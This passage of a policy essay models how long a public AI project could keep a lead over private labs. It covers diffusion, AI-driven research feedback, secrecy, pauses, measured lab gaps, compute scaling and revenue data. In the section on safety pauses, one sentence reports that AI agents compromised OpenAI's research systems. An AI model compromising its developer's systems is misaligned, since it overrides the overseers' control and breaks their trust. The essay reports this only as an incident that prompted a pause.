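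So the 81% follows from two judgments, and nobody has measured it. With the same 12-month catch-up time, the constant-speed version of the model implies that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight. The corresponding values of δ are about 24% and 7% a month, so the longest steady lead could be anywhere from four to 14 months. Gan, who calls the whole calibration illustrative, also assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that a developer needs four times as much computing power to do research twice as fast.

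The calibrated follower is also very weak on its own. At equal capability, its research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which the leader could match with less than 2% of its computing power. That is a poor description of OpenAI or Google. Gan tries stronger followers too, all of them six months behind when the leader stops:

| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's computing power | Initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
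|---|---|---|
| 2% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 50% | none | 6.0 months |
| 100% | none | 4.4 months |
| 400% | none | 2.4 months |

The last row extends Gan's formula to a follower with four times the leader's computing power. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to cover six months of progress because everyone has more chips than six months ago. The bottom three rows leave out diffusion, so a lab that had the chips and could also copy the leader would be even faster.

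The large private labs probably belong near the bottom of this table. A new public project would be unlikely to match their computing power, let alone have fifty times as much. If it led by six months through better ideas, it could probably pause for only two to six months before a well-equipped lab caught up. A public project would also face several labs that learn from one another and hire one another's staff, whereas each country in Gan's model has only one rival.

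The leader's margin, measured as the time a follower would need to catch up, can shrink even if neither side makes progress and the capability gap stays the same. Suppose both sides agree to pause development but keep buying chips. In Gan's main case, a follower that broke the agreement at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months at the start, 2.4 after a year and 1.2 after two.

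Gan also compares ways of lengthening the catch-up time. From a 12-month baseline, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. Halving diffusion helps less here than in the long run because the follower starts six months behind in each case, and the gap has not had time to widen. Against a lab that relies mainly on its own research, better secrecy would add very little, and only limiting the lab's access to chips or staff would make much difference.

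### When a lead feeds itself

A leader can also use its models to do research. If a better model writes better code and designs better experiments, the lab that has it improves faster, gets a still better model, and pulls away. In Gan's model, research with the same computing power is ten times as fast at the top of the capability range, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field, as it is at the bottom. A lab at full speed takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the range and three months to cover the second.

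The gap widens if the leader gains more from faster research than the follower gains from diffusion. To add this to the follower equation, suppose each point of capability adds r points a month to research speed for both leader and follower. A gap of G then gives the leader an extra rG a month, while diffusion gives the follower δG. If r is smaller than δ, the gap still settles, but at a higher level than it would without this effect, and twice as high when r is half of δ. If r is larger than δ, the gap grows without limit.

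At Gan's δ, r would therefore have to exceed 10.6% a month, which means that AI's contribution alone would have to keep doubling the leader's rate of progress every six and a half months.

Even then, the lead may grow in capability but shrink when measured in months. In another invented case, a public project is 30 points ahead of a lab that does equally good research at the same level of capability. The project is gaining 10 points a month, r is 15% and δ is 10%. A year later the gap has grown to 55 points, but the project is now gaining 60 points a month, so the lab's calendar lag has fallen from four months to one.

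The two measures matter to different people. A defence ministry comparing this year's models would see that the project's advantage has grown. An investor who asks how soon the lab will match what the project has today would be encouraged, because the lag is now a month. A self-reinforcing lead could therefore frighten a rival government without persuading a private lab to stop competing.

In Gan's simulation of an all-out race, which includes the feedback, the leader stays ahead to the end, though the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to a low of 9.9.

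The leader also has to keep its model to itself to get the full benefit. If a public project sells access to its best model, private labs can use that model as a research assistant and do their own research faster, even if the project publishes none of its methods.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence for strong feedback comes from Anthropic. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks working there, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on a broad capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

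These figures allow a rough comparison with the threshold. If Anthropic's speed rose to 1.9 times its old level over the year, it grew by about 5% a month. If it climbed steadily and averaged 1.9 times its old level over the year, it grew by nearly 10% a month. Counting only AI's share, the range is roughly 4.5% to 8%. All of these rates are below 10.6%, but if diffusion were as slow as 7% a month, the threshold would fall below the upper end of the range. The comparison also assumes that points on Anthropic's index behave like points in Gan's model, which nobody has checked.

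METR itself is cautious about the speedup. Other ways of analysing the scores give rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the speedup look larger than it was. A runaway lead would also require the speed to double again, and a single year of faster progress doesn't show that it will.

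Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some components of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, in an interview reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The lab's measurements may lag behind what its researchers experience, or Kavukcuoglu may have overstated AI's contribution.

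AI can do a great deal of research work without speeding up research very much overall. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Experiments per active researcher were at a record high, though the company had also acquired a lot more computing power. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck. If agents made half of all research work instantaneous and left the other half unchanged, research would go only twice as fast.

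OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) shows how uneven the automation is. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but only 25% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users (figures from Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

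Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the OpenAI and Google data to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do in real research. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that the best models of September 2026 could complete tasks about 27 hours long with 80% reliability. Naam estimates that the figure is about 12 minutes inside OpenAI, which is 133 times shorter, and about nine minutes inside Google.

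Naam's comparison is good evidence against imminent full automation but weaker evidence about feedback, because a researcher who can check an agent's work quickly may gain a lot even if the agent fails half the time. Anthropic might also be ahead of the others in this area, and Naam complains that it hasn't published comparable data.

Agents seem to be weakest at invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method. This is an example of diffusion, since a published idea made the next models better at research, whoever owned them.

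The evidence suggests that feedback exists, differs a lot between labs, and is probably still weaker than diffusion at Gan's central rate. A public project that took the lead today should therefore expect its advantage to level off rather than keep growing. That could change within a year or two if Anthropic's acceleration continues. The change wouldn't necessarily favour the public project, which would need research agents at least as good as those the private labs have been building into their daily work.

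### Secrecy, openness and slowing down

Secrecy is the obvious way to preserve a lead, and private labs already act as if it matters. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

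A government has some advantages in keeping secrets. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that stopping determined states from stealing a model's parameters may be impossible without government help. But a public project answers to parliaments and auditors, and an international one has to share its work with several governments. Projects that hire private labs as contractors, as MacAskill and the US-China Commission propose, would also have the followers' employees working on them.

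A project that hopes to make private labs give up has to show them that it is ahead, ideally without revealing how it got there. METR's work at Anthropic suggests this is partly possible, since METR could publish its overall conclusions while Anthropic withheld the details. But a lab with billions at stake may not trust an evaluator's conclusions, especially if the evaluator can't publish the evidence.

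Openness has the opposite effects. Giving the model away shrinks the income and prize that keep private labs going, as the exit rule showed, but it also speeds up their research. If publishing raised diffusion from 10% to 20% a month in the first invented example, the lasting lead would fall from 80 points to 40. The project could then safely stop for eight months instead of 16, before counting what the labs gain by using its model for research.

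In Gan's model of competing labs, full openness removes the race only if every lab publishes. The AI Futures Project similarly favours making all AI research public under an international agreement, but thinks it less desirable for the United States to do so alone.

Within a single country, the group proposes a narrower requirement that each company spend part of its computing power, perhaps 25% eventually, on safety research that it publishes. A company that included capability research in that share would fund the work alone and give its competitors the results, so it would have little reason to try. A public project could likewise publish its safety work and keep its training methods secret. But the group acknowledges that safety experiments on frontier models tend to reveal how those models work, and that researchers who avoid the newest code may produce less useful results.

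The project can also sell access to its model without publishing the parameters. This takes customers from private labs and keeps the training methods in-house. But unless the project refuses to serve them, the labs can still learn from the model's answers and use the model in their own research.

A project that slows down for safety gives up some of its lead, and how far it can slow without falling behind depends almost entirely on its rivals' own research. In Gan's main case, the follower is so weak that the leader stays ahead even if it devotes less than 1% of its computing power to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. Gan's formula puts the minimum at 25% against a follower with half the leader's computing power, and at the full 50% against one with as much as the leader. A public project facing an equally well-equipped lab can therefore slow down only until its lead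 runs out.

The leader also needs a large enough lead to respond if something goes wrong. At the lowest safe research share in the main case, the follower has almost caught up by the end, so the leader has no time left to respond.

Researchers disagree about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, when the danger is greatest and AI systems are good enough to help with safety research. Gan finds that late delay can backfire if a rival keeps racing. In his simulation, a monthly ceiling on risk raises the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down just as the follower is catching up with a very dangerous model of its own. A 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, lowers the chance to 29%.

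These percentages depend on two assumptions, that full-speed development by the leader alone carries a 75% risk and that the leader's success ends the danger from its rival. If the rival finishes anyway, the early pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. Gan's point about timing still matters for a public project with close competitors. The AI Futures Project itself says that delay at lower capability levels may be better when protection against theft and copying is weak.

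Real safety pauses have been partial so far. In July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it further restricted its Astra model. Computing power for Astra-class work in the affected programme fell by 59% within a week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction. A public project could likewise keep most of its researchers busy during a pause, though its best model would stop improving.

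Slowing down could even lengthen a lead if the project used the time to improve its security. The AI Futures Project suggests this for the United States, whose companies can't yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services. In the first invented example, a project that slowed from 10 points a month to 7 and halved diffusion would increase its lasting lead from 80 points to 100. But the lab in that example gains only 2 points a month from its own research. A lab that gained 8 would overtake the slower project no matter how good the project's security was.

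## Measured gaps between labs, and the lead extra computing could buy

Under Gan's gap equation, a steady lead could be anywhere from four to 14 months, depending on a diffusion rate that nobody has measured. The lags are easier to measure, and in 2026 the leading American labs were usually within two or three months of one another, while the best open-weight and Chinese models trailed them by roughly three to eight months.

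### Who has been first, and for how long

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the index in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and was the closest Google had come to the lead since February. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) also described a race among three labs that month, in which the leader depended on the test. Anthropic led the benchmark index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Google led Arena's ranking, which is based on the answers people prefer.

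First place changes hands often. The scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in spring 2026 give roughly this sequence:

| Company in first place | Since | Time in first place |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o3) | 16 April 2025 | 84 days |
| xAI (Grok 4) | 9 July 2025 | 29 days |
| OpenAI (GPT-5) | 7 August 2025 | 103 days |
| Google (Gemini 3 Pro) | 18 November 2025 | 23 days |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.3 Codex) | 11 December 2025 | 70 days |
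| Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 19 February 2026 | 14 days |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4 Pro, then GPT-5.5 Pro) | 5 March 2026 | still first in late April |

The lead changed six times in under eleven months, and each leader stayed ahead for about eight weeks on average. Soon afterwards, Anthropic took the lead, with Claude Fable 5 ahead on the Artificial Analysis index by mid-June, according to data collected in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026).

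Most of these changes in first place were close to ties. Grok 4 beat o3 by less than a fifth of a point, while the margin of error on each score runs from about three points below to seven above. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro took first place by more than two points. Two or three labs were probably level for most of the period, with whichever had released a model most recently ranked first.

Anthropic and Meta, the labs just behind the leader, each released a model in April 2026 that was about two months behind. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 roughly matched the score the leader had held until 19 February, and Meta's Muse Spark matched the score the leader had held until 5 February.

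A public project that took first place would therefore look like any other recent leader for about the first three months. Investors have watched OpenAI lose and regain the top position several times, so they would have little reason to treat another change of leader as a defeat until the public project had led for clearly longer than usual.

### How a score becomes a number of months

For followers further back, the measured lag depends a good deal on the method used. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that model. The average lag was four months, up from three in its study of January 2023 to October 2025.

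Moonshot, a Chinese lab, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. GPT-5, the last leader it clearly beat, had scored 150 the previous August, and Gemini 3 Pro raised the top score to 153.5 on 18 November. Kimi was five months behind if we count from the day the frontier passed its level, or more than eight months behind if we count from GPT-5's release.

Epoch counts from the later date, and it also counts near-ties in the open model's favor. It reruns the comparison many times on random resamples of the test results, and treats an open model as having caught up if it wins at least 5% of the time. If the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four. The same data can also give a lag of eight months, because the average gap was 8 points and the top score rose by about 12 points between April 2025 and April 2026.

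The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimates that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about eight months. It uses a method from school testing, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On its scale, every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. To calculate the gap in months, CAISI fits trend lines through the best models from each country and measures how far apart the lines are in time.

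DeepSeek's own tests implied a lag of only two months. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model scored within a few points of GPT-5.5 on well-known science and mathematics benchmarks. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI works for a government with a stake in the result, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing any scores. *How far behind are open models*, an independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open models four to six months behind on public tests, which developers can tune their models to, and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

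A single model can thus have several lags. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, which would put it at most two months behind. According to yaroslavvb, it matches a model 3.4 months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as comparable to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, but on cybersecurity it matched a model only four months old.

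In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a website. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this result with earlier estimates of a six- to 12-month lead. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, then the best open model, near the top of that range.

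The newest figures, from machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December.

| Follower | Date | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, on average | January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months (6 if ties don't count) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
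| GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | CAISI | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber only | June 2026 | CAISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, cyber only | October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | Raschka | 6 months |

Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the lags for open-weight and Chinese models largely cover the same companies. Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months* gives a longer-run average lag for Chinese models, covering the period since 2023.

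### What the tests leave out

Nearly all of these comparisons use models that the public can buy or download. Epoch AI warns that its figure may be too low because leading labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For example, its data include Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as an unreleased system without a score.

CAISI's tests give some idea of how much restricted models can affect the measured gap, because they included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations. On a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, the best generally available model in the comparison scored 41%, and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Including Mythos Preview widens the gap between GLM-5.2 and the top model from 20 to 36 percentage points.

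Trailing labs also have unreleased models, so a public project that thinks it leads by three months may be comparing its newest system with one that a private lab finished months earlier.

All the lags are also calendar lags, which look backward. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes this kind of gap from a forward-looking one, which is closer to catch-up time.

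### Why followers stay close

SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a frontier lab makes a research advance and jumps ahead, and then the others work out what it did and close the gap. By its measure, open models have taken half as long to catch up in each generation as in the one before. The lag Epoch measures grew slightly over the past year, so the halving may not continue. Still, neither source suggests that a lead of a year or more has been normal.

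Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how labs with a tenth of the leaders' computing power keep up with them. These labs could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models.

Rich labs probably have an advantage in inventing new methods, because they use most of their computing power for experiments and can pay the best researchers more. Copying is clearly fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information, and several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But rich labs also copy from poor ones, and researchers move between them in both directions. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

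Training on a stronger model's answers, loosely known as distillation, is the most one-sided of these routes, since only the lab that is behind has much to gain. When DeepSeek trained a mid-sized model from Alibaba on the output of its own much larger R1, the smaller model scored 94% on a mathematics benchmark and 62% on a harder science test, compared with R1's 97% and 72%. The smallest model trained this way scored 34% on the science test. Epoch guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a lab needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. It doesn't replace the long trial-and-error training that reasoning models need, and the leader can prevent it by keeping its best model private.

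Distillation has also become a political dispute. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and about 4 billion can be enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and The Decoder suggested that this might explain Kimi K3's weak cyber results. American labs block many cyber requests, so Moonshot would presumably have had less to copy.

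Private labs that distilled a public project's model would come close to matching it but couldn't surpass it that way. In the exit rule's terms, distillation lowers the cost of the next model more than it raises the chance of winning.

Computing power is harder to copy. In April 2026 Epoch AI expected the American frontier labs to soon have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of chips. Export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry hold the Chinese labs back, though those labs can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud. Epoch thinks that computing power determines who can compete at the frontier, and that the US–China gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap may be widening.

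### How many months a larger training run buys

MacAskill's plan relies on this advantage. In the Forethought note he wants the international project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. A multiple like this becomes a number of months if one asks how long the rest of the industry would take to reach the same size:

months = 12 × ln(multiple) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

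If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, three times the computing power gives a lead of about nine months, and ten times gives about 18. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses fourfold growth, which is the same rate as Gan's assumption that computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, the leads are 9.5 and 20 months.

| Yearly growth of the largest runs | Three times larger | Ten times larger |
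|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 19 months | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 12 months | 25 months |
| 4-fold | 9.5 months | 20 months |
| 5-fold | 8 months | 17 months |

The slower rates in the table are plausible. According to the June 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, capital spending by the biggest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, which is growth of about 50% a year. Berg and Ho assume that each dollar buys 30% more computing every year. At those rates, the computing power on sale roughly doubles each year, and the largest training runs can grow faster than that only by taking a bigger share of the total.

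These are months of growth in computing, and each adds less than a month of progress in capability. Part of each year's progress comes from better methods and data, which a larger run does not speed up. Suppose better methods triple the value of each unit of computing every year. Total progress is then equivalent to twelvefold annual growth in computing, and the larger runs equal about five and 11 months of that progress.

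A much larger training run can also fail to secure a lasting lead. By Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for both models, xAI used more than seven times as much computing to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet GPT-5 overtook it within a month. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 slightly exceeded Grok 4's score with little more than a hundredth of its training computing. Very large runs also take a long time to prepare. Berg and Ho think the trial runs needed to reduce the risk of failure help explain why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected.

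The Chinese labs offer a rough check on the arithmetic. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI. At fourfold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes 20 months. But CAISI estimates that GLM-5.2 was only six months behind the American frontier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro eight. If a public project's extra computing produced a lead at the same rate, a tenfold advantage would put it six to eight months ahead, and a threefold advantage three or four.

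That conversion could be wrong in either direction. The Chinese labs had American models to learn from, so a project that kept its best model private might hold a longer lead. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be stronger followers than Z.ai and have more experience than the project itself, which could shorten the lead. A lead of six to eight months would still be longer than any company's stay in first place since April 2025, so it would be hard to dismiss as a lucky release. With the invented figures used for the exit rule, though, it is too short to make labs quit unless the prize for first place has almost disappeared.

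The lead is also temporary. If the project trains one model with ten times the usual computing and then stops scaling up, the other labs reach that size 20 months later. To stay ten times ahead, its training runs have to grow fourfold every year as well. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading training run in 2028 would cost $6.6 billion, so a run ten times larger would cost $66 billion. If the trend continued, keeping the tenfold lead would take a run costing more than $350 billion in 2030. MacAskill's forecast is far higher, at $1 trillion for the largest ordinary run by the end of the decade. He doubts that governments would easily put even that sum into one project, let alone the $10 trillion needed for a run ten times larger, so he wants the project to start fairly soon.

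### The largest possible national project

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that an American national project with a budget the size of the Apollo programme's could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. At its peak, Apollo cost 0.8% of American GDP, or about $244 billion a year in today's economy, and the Manhattan Project cost 0.4%, or about $122 billion. The training run would be about 500 times the largest known when they wrote, and about two years ahead of the existing trend. It would use the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City's average demand. Berg and Ho don't think power would be the main obstacle, because the government could give the project priority under the Defense Production Act.

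By April 2026, American cloud companies were building data centres on a larger scale than either programme at its peak, according to Epoch AI. An Apollo-sized budget would probably still exceed what any single lab can spend, but no longer what the whole industry spends.

The estimate also assumes that the government pools the private sector's chips. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling, with no extra money, would give one project four to five times the computing of the largest existing one and would move progress forward by about a year. The conversion formula gives a similar result of 12 to 14 months at fourfold growth. But that year is a lead over where the industry would otherwise have been. The project would have absorbed the chips of the domestic labs that might have competed with it, so it could outcompete only foreign labs.

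Without pooling, the project would have to buy its chips in the same market as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Berg and Ho don't account for how such a large new buyer would affect prices. Its demand might slow the private labs by raising chip prices, but the project would pay the higher prices too, so the same budget would buy a smaller lead.

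## Usage and revenue data on whether the best model wins the market

A public project with a lead of six to eight months would still need customers who cared about that lead. In 2025 and 2026, customers paid for capability mainly in demanding work such as software engineering. Elsewhere, habit, price and distribution mattered more, and the company with the top-ranked model was often not the one gaining customers.

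### Rankings and sales at the same dates

Anthropic grew fastest in a year when it never ranked first on Epoch AI's index. The payments company Ramp tracks the share of its American business customers that pay each AI company. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* reported that 35.8% paid OpenAI and 14.3% paid Anthropic in October 2025. Six months later, OpenAI's models ranked first, but Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among these customers.

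Revenue moved the same way. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

Google, by contrast, took first place twice but lost share in the API market, where businesses pay to connect their own software to a lab's models. Its share of spending fell from 21% in 2025 to 9% in September 2026, while Anthropic's rose from 40% to 55% and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%. These estimates come from *2026* (2026), the annual report of Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

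xAI led briefly in the summer of 2025, and its annualised revenue was still below $1 billion late that year, according to Epoch AI. Its business sales took off only after others had moved ahead. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 6.3% of Ramp's customers paid the company, now called SpaceXAI, in October 2026, up from 4.1% a month earlier.

Menlo Ventures nevertheless concludes that "money follows capability", which may be true of the specific capability customers were buying. Epoch's index combines many skills, but engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. The venture firm a16z surveyed companies about their AI purchases and attributed much of Anthropic's gain to coding. Three-quarters of the Anthropic customers surveyed were using the company's newest models. A lab can therefore rank second overall but first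 in the skill that brings in the most money, and a public project with the best average score could fail to win those customers.

By late 2026 the top two labs were close in both model quality and revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score in November, with annualised revenues of $81 billion and about $70 billion. OpenAI's own figure is $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that Anthropic records the full amount customers pay through cloud providers, while OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. Accounting therefore explains about two-thirds of the $31 billion gap between Anthropic's revenue and OpenAI's own figure.

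### Consumers

ChatGPT has kept the largest audience even when OpenAI's models were not the best. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Gemini's count includes people who open the app only once a month, so the gap is wider than the difference between the two figures. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026) reports that in August ChatGPT's website had about twice as many visits as Gemini's and six times as many as Claude's. On phones, ChatGPT had 2.5 times as many monthly users as Gemini and 14 times as many as Claude.

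Anthropic can still earn more than OpenAI because most chatbot users pay nothing. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied the card payments of 174 million American consumers. In April 2026, 2.9% paid for at least one of the four major services; 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. Moore, using a different payment panel, puts the share paying for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude at 4.5% in August. Consumers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, compared with 60% of OpenAI's at the start of 2026.

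Egan and colleagues found that the major providers keep only 20–45% of their subscribers for a year. Switching increases around major model releases, so a better model attracts some customers. But subscribers are very sensitive to price and increasingly treat the services as close substitutes. Egan and colleagues conclude that no provider is likely to keep much pricing power unless it reaches a level of quality that rivals can't match. No provider reached that level during the study period, but a public project with an eight-month lead might.

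A popular public chatbot wouldn't necessarily take users from private ones. The University of Maryland summarises a study of app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. The study found that major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little sign that the leading assistants were taking users from one another.

### Businesses

*Nobody Wants Anthropic's Best AI Model Anymore* (Landymore, August 2026) described customers turning away from Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful and most expensive model. Among 70,000 US companies that use Ramp, Fable 5's share of spending on Anthropic's tools had levelled off at 11%. Companies kept it for their most complex tasks and gave the rest to cheaper models, including Anthropic's older ones. "Most people don't need to operate at the frontier," said Miles Clements, a partner at Accel, which has invested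 $1 billion in Anthropic.

But customers who avoided the most expensive model may still have chosen a strong one. By Kharazian's figures, Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and OpenAI's Sol and Astra models together accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% in September. By then Opus 5.5 ranked above Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, so a company could pay less and still get one of the best models.

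Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. The median company in that top group spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with about $16 for the median company overall. The biggest spenders are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. A public project could therefore sign up thousands of ordinary firms without reducing the private labs' revenue much.

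Adoption figures don't show this concentration. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts any payment during the month. So a company with a single $20 subscription counts as much as one that spends millions.

### Cheap Chinese models

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they work well, cost little and are easy to customise. The Record reported that their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. How large this shift looks depends heavily on which customers are counted.

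*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) explains that developers who use OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models, can switch models by changing one string of text. Habit therefore does little to keep them on one model. In August, Minevich reported in *The AI 'death zone' is here* (2026) that Chinese models accounted for more than 60% of OpenRouter's traffic.

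Open-weight models account for 19% of usage among American enterprises but only 4% of spending, according to a Menlo Ventures report that surveyed nearly 400 US decision-makers. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), which gives further details of the report, says open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed ones, a difference large enough to explain the gap. Open models' share of usage rose from 11% to 19% in a year, but prices fell so quickly that their share of spending dropped from 6% to 4%. Chinese models account for 89% of spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone accounts for 61%.

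Companies mostly use these models alongside American ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* uses payments to model-serving platforms as an imperfect proxy for the adoption of open and Chinese models. In June 2026, 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI used such a platform, and 96.4% of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. These businesses spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the typical AI-buying business.

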